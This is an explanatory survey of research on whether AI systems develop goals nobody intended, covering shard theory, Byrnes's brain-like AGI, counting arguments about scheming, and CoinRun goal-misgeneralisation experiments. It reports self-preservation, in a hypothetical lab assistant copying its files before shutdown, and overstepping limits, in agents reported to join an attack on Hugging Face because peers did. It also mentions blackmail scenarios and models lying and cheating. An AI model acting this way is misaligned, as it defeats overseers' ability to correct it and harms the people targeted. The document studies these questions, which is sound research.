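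Anthropic trains Claude using a document of this kind, which it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it wants Claude to have certain values, and hopes that Claude will examine and come to endorse them. It also accepts that its training methods are imperfect and that a model could end up with mistaken values without knowing it. Partly for this reason, it asks Claude to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining people's ability to correct it.

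This is an explicit plan for dealing with learned goals that nobody intended. Its weakness is that Claude has to learn to accept correction through the same imperfect training that might give it the wrong values. And if Claude really examines its values, it might not endorse them.

### Many motives instead of one goal

Kokotajlo's if-else mixtures resemble an earlier idea, shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues set out in a series of forum posts, *Shard Theory* (2022). A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that is active only in certain situations. Quintin Pope is the commenter who argued that a learning system has a range of values that depend on context.

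*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Alex Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this produces a friendship shard that influences the person's choices in similar situations.

If shard theory is right, the laboratory assistant may have no single goal. One shard might favour careful analysis when the assistant has data, another might favour pleasing the staff when they ask questions, and a third might resist interruptions. The third could explain the copied files but reveal little about how the assistant behaves the rest of the time.

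*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces a list of nine main claims that a forum user, LawrenceC, attributed to the theory. They include the claims that shards usually care about things in the world as the agent understands it, not about reward itself, that the order in which values form matters a great deal, and that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when they reward it. Udell's overview of shard theory (2022) describes the programme as an attempt to explain how patterns of reward systematically relate to the values an agent learns. Developers could use such an explanation to choose a training schedule based on the values it would produce.

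LawrenceC's list also includes the claim that goal misgeneralisation is not a problem for alignment, which contradicts Hubinger and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is over what to compare AI training to. Hubinger and colleagues compared it to evolution, which Pope calls a bad analogy in one of his posts in the series. AXRP (2023), a podcast on which he discussed the theory, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with learning in a human lifetime. This comparison is more encouraging, because many children come to care about roughly what their parents hoped they would.

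Shard theory has since lost momentum. One of its developers has written that they got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material, and that they had not confirmed some of their basic suspicions about real systems by experiment. A critic complains that shard theory is not a hypothesis, because it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of rules of thumb. The critic also thinks its supporters avoid the most interesting question, which is how shards could come to act together as a single rational agent. This is a serious omission for AGI, because a system is much more dangerous when its motives work together towards a plan than when they rarely do.

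### The reward function nobody knows how to write

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also starts from how people learn but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. He works on the safety of *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical system that would learn in broadly the same way as the human brain.

Byrnes (2024), in *My AGI safety research*, divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and learns throughout life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes mostly from the genes and supplies innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating good when we are hungry. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this view and predicts that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the innate part trains the learning part.

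In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the equivalent of the innate drives, mainly through a *reward function*, code that scores how well things are going. But the AGI has to choose between plans before it receives any reward for them, so it also learns a *value function*, which estimates how good each plan would be. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) identifies a possible failure in each function.

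First, the reward function may reward the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines a 700-page philosophy book on how an AGI should behave, and says that nobody knows how to turn it into code that outputs a score. Researchers therefore look for substitutes that a program can score. In one proposal, two copies of an AGI debate a question and the winner gets a point. The program rewards winning because nobody can write one that rewards the right answer without knowing what it is, though debate seems a strange way to find that answer. Programmers may also need to reward curiosity to make an AGI capable at all. An AGI curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

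Second, the value function may not match the reward function. If an AGI loses points whenever someone catches it lying, it might learn either that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, since both fit its experience equally well. It might also misidentify the cause of a reward. If Tessa punches you and you mistake her for her identical twin Jessa, you will be nervous around Jessa.

Byrnes calls these failures of outer and inner alignment, but says he uses the terms slightly differently from Hubinger and colleagues. In the analogy with evolution, evolution shapes innate drives, which then shape a person's desires. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, which removes one source of error. This is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, though he doesn't think anyone yet knows what the programmers should write.

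### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default. It would pursue its goals without caring whether people lived or died, and would be nice to them only while that was useful.

Byrnes begins by asking how an AI can do anything impressive. It can't found a company or write a proof by acting at random. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who can do such things, or it wants certain results and searches for actions that will bring them about.

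Byrnes thinks today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation. When a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, it also learns to write that fragment. In his example, which uses partly made-up numbers, an untrained model has a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance rises to 0.1% after the model learns from human text, to 1% after people score its answers, and to 30% after it practises on problems that a program can check. Learning from text multiplies the chance by 10<sup>47</sup> and the later training multiplies it by 300, so text accounts for about 95% of the improvement when measured in factors of ten.

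A system that copies people's behaviour also picks up their motives, because the motives help produce the behaviour. A brain-like AGI would not acquire human motives this way. Byrnes asks us to imagine someone with no social instincts who sees a man queueing for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but doesn't want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. A brain-like AGI could likewise learn everything about human kindness without wanting to be kind. Its desires would come from its reward function, and it would look for the most effective way to satisfy them. For example, it might drug people if it wanted them to be happy.

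Byrnes thinks language models could become more like this as developers train them more heavily for results. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that after learning from text, 60% of a model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 2% is nice but would turn vicious given a good opportunity, and 38% is incoherent or grumpy. People then score the model's answers, and training removes the incoherent and grumpy behaviour. The people scoring can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1, and their shares become about 97% and 3%. If developers next reward the model only for succeeding at tasks, Byrnes expects the 3% to grow. He cites reports from heavy users that newer models, which have had more of this training, lie and cheat more.

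A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, suggested that a language model might keep human-like goals even as further training made it much more capable. In reply, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented science and industry. For the models to do the same, they would need a process for choosing which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes claims that this process would have to select ideas that helped achieve results, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

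The comparison with humans makes this less convincing. People have selected ideas by their results for thousands of years without all becoming ruthless, which Byrnes attributes to their social instincts. The commenter argued that a model might acquire something like those instincts by imitation and use them to guide what it learned next. To rule this out, Byrnes needs evidence that training for results erases such values, which a thought experiment can't provide. His argument is stronger for an AI that never learns by imitation, but nobody has built a brain-like AGI.

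### Borrowing human social instincts

If the reward function determines what an AGI wants, a better reward function could make it kind. Byrnes's later review, also called *My AGI safety research* (2025), sketches two possible solutions. Developers could try to give the AGI a particular desire directly, such as wanting to follow the law. Or they could work out how human social instincts arise and write something similar into the reward function. He thinks both plans have severe problems and may not work at all.

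His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) explore the second plan. Byrnes focuses on two instincts. The first, which he calls *Sympathy Reward*, makes us feel good when we think a friend is happy. This wouldn't be enough for an AGI, since one that wanted only to produce pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. The second, *Approval Reward*, makes us feel good when a friend thinks well of us. In people, this can develop into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching.

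But an AGI that wants approval might learn to seem honest, which is easier than learning to be honest. Byrnes therefore looks for a source of pride other than approval. In his example, a man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and comes to see this as part of who he is. Similarly, an AGI that innately disliked confusion might come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling it to people.

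Byrnes takes this idea partly from his own temperament and says it needs much more scrutiny. He also worries that human decency depends on people having roughly equal power. He concludes that some forms of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if developers set up the AGI's motives correctly.

### Machines that don't know what people want

Stuart Russell thinks developers should stop trying to give machines a complete objective in advance. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour.

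Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the laboratory assistant is considering an expensive experiment. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the head of the laboratory would value the experiment at +40, and a 30% chance that she would value it at −60. Running the experiment without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, and abandoning it has a value of 0. The assistant does best by proposing the experiment and letting her stop it, because she will stop it only if she dislikes it, which gives an expected value of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

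The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident about what she wants. Suppose it is 99% sure that she would like the experiment, and knows that she makes the wrong decision one time in five. Running the experiment without asking has an expected value of 39, compared with about 32 for asking. The assistant will therefore go ahead, which is dangerous if it has misunderstood her.

The proposal therefore mainly addresses unwanted instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, and the difficulty of specifying the right objective. It doesn't explain how to produce a machine that wants to satisfy people's preferences. Byrnes makes this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of the idea, which he says describes what we would like an AGI to do but doesn't provide a reward function that would make it do so. If training has instead taught the assistant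 to keep its own runs going, it may predict the head's preferences perfectly and still not ask her, because she might say no.

### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would rather not give a powerful system any goals. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked whether a compound would slow the growth of a bacterium, it might answer "70%" without having any preference about whether anyone tested the compound.

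A Scientist AI could also supervise AI agents that do have goals. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

This approach avoids both instrumental and learned goals if training produces a system without preferences, which isn't guaranteed. Some predictions affect whether they come true, such as a prediction that a project will attract funding. A system that learned to make its predictions come true, and not just to make accurate ones, would have acquired a goal. People could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some result and then taking that action.

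Byrnes generally doubts that people can solve the problem by building AGIs with no preferences about the future. They might fail, and even if they succeeded, a less cautious company would build a more useful AGI that had such preferences. In his view, "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done." Bengio's plan partly answers this, because a Scientist AI could supervise the agents that get things done. But those agents would still have whatever goals their training gave them, so safety would depend on the Scientist AI recognising harmful plans made by systems that might be as capable as it is.

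### Goals that change after training

The programmes cover different kinds of goals because they look for the source of goals in different places.

| Programme | Where goals mainly come from | Which of an AI's "own goals" it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Goals Forecast | Instructions, scores and training text | Mostly learned goals; briefly, goals from moral reasoning |
| Written values | A text that developers use in training | Learned goals, with some attention to reflection |
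| Shard theory | Rewards that strengthen different motives in different situations | Learned goals, and to some extent changes in them |
| Brain-like AGI | A reward function and what the system learns from it | Instrumental, learned and revised goals |
| Russell's uncertain machines | People's preferences, which the machine infers | Instrumental goals |
| Scientist AI | Training systems to act | Instrumental and learned goals, by trying to avoid both |

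Few of these programmes cover an AI that revises its final goal in much detail. Russell's machine changes its estimate of what people want, but its final goal of satisfying them is supposed to stay the same. Kokotajlo gives the possibility a few sentences under "something else", noting that some people study philosophy and adopt grand new ambitions, and that an AI might do the same. Under the same heading, he mentions the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds would discover and obey an objective morality. This is the closest any of these programmes comes to a goal reached by reason alone. The series by Pope and colleagues includes a post by Turner on avoiding value drift, and LessWrong's page on *shard theory* suggests that negotiation between shards might explain why people change their values after moral reflection.

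Byrnes is the exception. He expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning for as long as it runs, so a test of its motives before release would be weak evidence of its motives years later. In *The technical alignment problem*, he imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years. It then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and no longer values human lives above rocks. It has applied its old values to new beliefs about the world, without any change to its reward function.

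An AGI might also have preferences about its own preferences. For example, it could want to obey the law but wish that it didn't, and look for a way to change itself. Byrnes thinks it is more likely to try to keep that desire, because wanting to obey the law gives it a reason to go on wanting to. But this tendency is a problem during training, when the AGI's motives start out random and developers need to be able to change them. Developers then have to get through what Byrnes calls a "terrifying" transition, from an AGI too incompetent to resist correction to one that could resist but needs to welcome it.

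Byrnes also sees no comfortable way to deal with later changes in an AGI's values, a problem his 2026 notes call the "value drift dilemma". If developers leave all of an AGI's values open to change, they can't predict what it will want after great changes in technology and knowledge. If they permanently fix some, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral progress and may make the AGI brittle in situations they never imagined. Byrnes leans towards leaving the values open, as people do with their descendants, and trusting the AGI to protect what matters to it. That would be reasonable only if the AGI already cared about the right things when it became able to protect them.

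## The case that AI systems will not have troublesome goals of their own

Kokotajlo, Byrnes and Bengio disagree about where an AI's goals would come from, but each thinks it could end up with goals that nobody intended. Other critics think people worry about this too much. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI has no goals of its own to impose on people, contrary to what he calls a "common fear" about superhuman AI. Rohin Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, found a "pervasive assumption" in writing on AI risk that any superintelligent AI would pursue some long-term goal and adopt the usual instrumental goals.

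This is the opposite of the Futurium member's complaint. These critics would not argue against a worry that nobody had, so their arguments are evidence that the field noticed the possibility. Shah even claims the field had the opposite blind spot. He had trouble imagining any alternative to the assumption because writers so rarely stated it. But these critics mostly discuss instrumental and learned goals, so their arguments are weaker evidence that the field considered final goals that change.

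They also doubt different things. One may doubt that AI systems will have goals of their own at all. Another may expect such goals but doubt that they will be dangerous. A third may accept the danger but think other problems deserve priority.

### Intelligence without goals

Shah argues that a superintelligent system doesn't have to pursue anything. People who disagree often cite *coherence arguments*, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a waiter can keep offering you swaps until you run out of money. A superintelligence would presumably avoid this, so it seems it must have consistent preferences and act to satisfy them.

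But these arguments begin with an agent that has preferences. A program can choose actions without having preferences, because its programmers wrote it that way. A commenter cites a system that proves or disproves statements from a database. One can describe it as wanting to reach the right answer, much as one can describe a rock as wanting to hold its molecules together.

People might get useful work from more limited systems through Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that many separate services would cooperate on hard problems. In Shah's sketch, one service spends an hour writing a plan, and another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the service that follows. If the laboratory used services like these to study its forty compounds, none of them would have a reason to copy files before a weekend shutdown, because none would have goals that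 extended beyond its own hour.

The best reply comes from Shah himself, who thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. A commenter added that the alternatives have to be both safe and efficient, and that competition might gradually turn them into goal-directed agents anyway. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped to convince developers of this. He admitted that they might underestimate the chance or be competing too hard to care.

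So Shah gives a reason to look for other designs, but little reason to expect companies to choose them. He claims only that we don't know enough to rule such designs out.

### What counting possible goals can show

If companies do build goal-directed agents, one argument for expecting them to have bad goals is that so many bad goals are possible. A huge variety of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and seize power later, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well without such a plan. Training should therefore usually produce a schemer. Carlsmith sets out this *counting argument* in his report on scheming, though he prefers a looser version, in which scheming merely deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise.

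Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new examples than work on them. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always memorise their training data and learn nothing general.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on only 992 pairs, which leaves about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> ways to assign answers to the rest. Almost all of these are nonsense, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

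Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training somehow avoids them, so it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. If we pick the chord's two ends at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick its midpoint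 at random within the circle, it is 1/4. If we pick a random radius and then a random point along it for the midpoint, it is 1/2. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

Hubinger replied in a comment on the parody that some people make the simple counting argument, but he does not. A better version takes into account how easily training can reach each goal. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so if we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise, as they do.

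An invented example shows how much depends on this weighting. Suppose one intended goal and 500 unwanted goals would all earn a perfect score in training.

| How likely training is to reach the intended goal, compared with any one unwanted goal | Chance of getting the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 / 501 = 0.2% |
| 100 times as likely | 100 / 600 = 17% |
| 1,000 times as likely | 1,000 / 1,500 = 67% |
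| 10,000 times as likely | 10,000 / 10,500 = 95% |

The number of unwanted goals is the same in every row. It matters, but it tells us very little until we know the weighting.

Byrnes argued in a comment on the same post that the weighting may not favour the intended goal, because "pursue whatever happens to be stored here" could be a simpler design than "pursue helpfulness", and nearly anything stored there would be unwanted.

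One experiment looks encouraging. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin rather than follow some bizarre rule that also fit both kinds of episode. Byrnes answered that this agent was far too simple to scheme. For a system that can scheme, he argued, every goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, which was Cotra's point about Alex. Byrnes accepted that counting possible goals would be negligible evidence if we could rule out scheming for other reasons.

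Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes the unweighted counting argument, but it can't justify such a low estimate. To show that training avoids schemers, they need evidence about what training favours, which they offer only briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

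*Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AI. The paper compares minds to animals. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. Mice have legs anyway, because natural selection favoured them.

A commenter who defended counting arguments there put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at practically zero. The estimate rose to about 20% for a network that had learned from human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter made these numbers up on the spot, but they show that the disagreement is about training, since even a defender of counting arguments thinks the odds depend mostly on it.

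### Is there a goal behind the behaviour?

Belrose and Pope also doubt the counting argument's assumption that an AI has a goal that we could list among the alternatives. They call the view that goals are distinct things inside an AI that explain its behaviour *goal realism*. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that a goal is just a convenient summary of how the AI behaves. Belrose describes this objection as a fallback for readers who still want to apply some form of the principle of indifference to goals.

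Belrose and Pope's best example is a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in its pond are usually flies, so a frog aiming at flies would catch the same meals as one aiming at black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection seemed unable to favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no such precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that got enough to eat, and training only has to produce AI systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

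But what the frog snaps at matters a great deal if someone rolls black pellets past it. The maze agent is in the same position when it meets a red chair and a blue door. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Other researchers ask a very similar question when they study goal misgeneralisation. Goal reductionism offers a different way to investigate it, through the behaviour shown in the training data, but does not rule out the agent going to the chair.

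They also argue that an explicit objective inside an AI wouldn't necessarily make it scheme. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to write plans for operations, then picks the plan a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the hospital generated vastly more plans, the chosen one might be for staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate on anyone. That would make it a terrible hospital, but it wouldn't blackmail its managers, because the second program learned to recognise risky plans from past cases, and nothing in those cases would make blackmail look especially safe.

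This is a good reason not to assume that every search for high scores leads to a bid for power. It is less reassuring about an agent that can predict the effects of its plans, because such an agent could work out that blackmail would succeed.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. If it says it wants to survive, we needn't conclude that it wants anything, because human writing is full of people and fictional machines who want to survive. The laboratory assistant might likewise have copied its files because something in its notes led it to continue the familiar story of an AI that escapes.

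If that explanation is right, the staff might only have to change the role the chatbot plays. But Shanahan and his colleagues point out that a chatbot that only acts out an instinct for survival could still do real harm. Similarly, a chatbot playing a thief might really take money if it had access to a bank's computers.

### Goals that come from users, and values that come from text

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives a biological reason to think that AI systems lack goals of their own. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, so natural selection gave them drives to do this and to compete for what they need. An AI has no such history. If its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. Developers and users favour useful systems, which in his view makes AI submissive rather than domineering. He calls AI *allotelic*, meaning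 its goals come from others, and says it can at most form goals that serve the one a user gave it.

That exception is broad. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also thinks that AI systems, like beds, get their ends from outside. But he adds that achieving an end requires certain things to be in place, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard to cut wood, even though it has no wish to cut anything. Similarly, an AI that pursues an imposed end over a long time will tend to need resources and to keep running, even if, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it has no instinct for survival.

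Heylighen notes, for example, that an AI asked to help a user who is about to be dismissed might look for incriminating evidence and use it to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent obvious misconduct like this by training the AI to avoid it. His argument therefore counts against a final goal of self-preservation or domination that arises the way animals' drives did. It doesn't rule out instrumental goals, or a final goal that training produces in another way.

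He also argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for language models, because intelligence can't work without values. No agent can examine every possibility. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns can be played in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and there are 10<sup>2,000</sup> ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of these, and it uses its values to decide which are worth considering. Language models learn to do this from human writing, so they acquire human knowledge and human values together.

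On this view, the paperclip scenario can't happen with a language model. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, the model would look for plausible steps, such as better machines and cheaper materials. It would never propose making paperclips out of people, because almost nothing in its training suggests this is a sensible step.

The argument works against a machine that evaluates every possible plan, but an AI system could cause trouble without doing that. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10<sup>88</sup> games, and a person can want more money without listing everything it could buy. The argument also fails to refute Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis, which says only that intelligent agents with strange goals could exist, because those agents wouldn't need to evaluate every plan either.

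Heylighen's argument is more persuasive as a prediction about language models, though it is strongest for models that mainly imitate people. Byrnes expects that further training to get results will erode what models learned from people. Heylighen himself says that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes. He thinks a company would be misguided to do this, since the system would become less flexible and less useful. But a company might do it gradually, with each round of training making the model a little better at its tasks.

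*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to have preferences very different from ours. It argues that this claim has no basis in evidence and that they offer no theory that data could refute. If this is right, Heylighen's more familiar kind of AI becomes more plausible. Such an AI might still be unsafe, since human writing also records how people have pursued power.

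### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mainly doubts that unwanted goals will be very dangerous. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry much about it.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI systems will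 be catastrophically dangerous has to show that they will lack comparable scruples.

Thorstad expects goal misgeneralisation, which might seem to be evidence of troublesome goals, to become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and experience a wider range of situations. The agents that hoarded keys and ignored boxes were very simple, while language models have learned from text on nearly every subject.

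To illustrate this, he put two questions to GPT-4o, which he describes as "far from the best model". He first asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as in a scenario of Russell's. It said no, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He then asked about collecting keys without opening any chests, and it answered that this would be inefficient.

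The answers show that the model could recognise a bad plan, but they are poor evidence of what it would be motivated to do during a long task. Cotra's Alex would answer both questions perfectly, like Dung's superintelligence with its ethics papers.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the same gap in practice. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports METR's finding that agents recognised the attack as unintended and took part anyway. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Those agents might well have passed Thorstad's test. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into a company while being tested is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to that.

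Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known attempt by Alex Turner and colleagues, who consider an agent moving between states that each carry a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states and ask which move is best under most arrangements.

In a simplified version, an agent can either switch off or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever state it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and four of them put the 3 in the room. "Most" reward functions therefore favour staying on, simply because there are more ways to be on than off.

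Thorstad objects by adding a third option, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where every state is a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward will be there in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77%. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose to enter Dreamland and spend forever on harmless activities.

If real agents would do that, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see little difference between one dream and another, then we can't predict what an agent will choose from the number of available states, and the theorem is also weak evidence about whether it would resist being switched off. As with counting goals, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

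This doesn't refute Omohundro and Bostrom's older argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. But that argument doesn't establish how far an agent would go to gain power, which is Thorstad's question. He has shown that a catastrophe doesn't follow from the usefulness of power. Anyone about to give an AI control of something important would still want evidence that it has scruples about how it gains power.

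The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this evidence to accumulate through ordinary business use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep control of it, as they have with other technologies. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, people would soon stop using it and would not put it in charge of a factory.

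Their argument works for faults that show up in small jobs. It works less well for a system that behaves properly until it has more power, or for one whose unwanted goal makes no difference until its circumstances change. Großmann agrees with them that people and institutions will shape the effects of AI, but points out that institutions will also change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

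### Looking beyond the single system

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doesn't deny that training can produce unwanted goals, and he cites goal misgeneralisation and deception as unsolved problems. But he thinks researchers put too much hope in getting individual AI systems right, and that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay other measures that society already needs.

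He also argues that alignment has no settled target. People want conflicting things and change their minds, and AI systems may help to change them. After an accident, people can easily call the outcome "unintended" and blame the AI's goals, when the fault lay in an instruction that nobody had thought through. He therefore wants people to specify what an AI should do before they judge whether it has done something else.

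He also argues that nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet such a specification in every situation, and that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million tasks and performs 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

Even well-behaved systems could do harm together. In one study he cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of AI agents whose models had learned to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, agents that tended to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite of the position each would have taken alone. Some harms require no unwanted goal. If a program sends more police to one district, they will record more crime there, and the program may then send still more police.

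But a problem in the group may begin with its members. Großmann concedes that none of the studies of groups establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The attack on Hugging Face could support either side. The agent that decided to continue gave its peers' behaviour as a reason, but an agent more firmly committed to the rules might have stopped. Researchers therefore can't ignore the goals of individual systems just because groups have problems of their own.

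Großmann does identify a gap in the usual picture of an AGI as a single agent with a single set of goals. A large group of AI agents might consistently work towards something that nobody requested and none of them would pursue alone. It would be natural to call this the group's own goal, though examining each agent separately might not reveal it. Researchers have not missed this possibility either, since Großmann cites work on collusion between AI agents and on whether groups of them stay aligned.

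## What experiments show about goals in present systems

Much of the dispute depends on what each agent learns in training, whether problems start in a group of agents or in a single one. Experiments can test whether trained systems acquire goals that nobody set, and whether those goals last or change. The results are clearest for very simple agents and harder to interpret for more capable systems.

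### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin-collecting agent that Byrnes considered too simple to scheme played CoinRun, a video game where a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues present this as part of the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation.

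A success rate alone can hide whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. But an agent can also run into the coin on its way elsewhere, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The 3.63-percentage-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

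Is "go to the right-hand end" really the agent's goal? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward. In the other, it is a mere device following a fixed routine. They say its goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average, the first explanation makes its path more probable:

p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > p<sub>dev</sub>(τ)

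An agent that finds a new way round every obstacle and always ends up at the right-hand wall would probably pass this test, since few fixed routines would produce such paths. But the researchers calculated these probabilities only for a much simpler grid world. For CoinRun they relied on watching the agent, and they acknowledge that it might have had another goal, such as reaching a tall wall, though further experiments favoured "move right".

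The part of the agent that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated how well the game was going had learned to value a particular location. This mismatch fits Belrose and Pope's suspicion that a "goal" may be only a convenient summary of behaviour. Even so, the summary correctly predicts that the agent will miss the coin.

Later work has mostly looked for remedies. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels had already greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could learn to get coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. *CoinRun* reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards.

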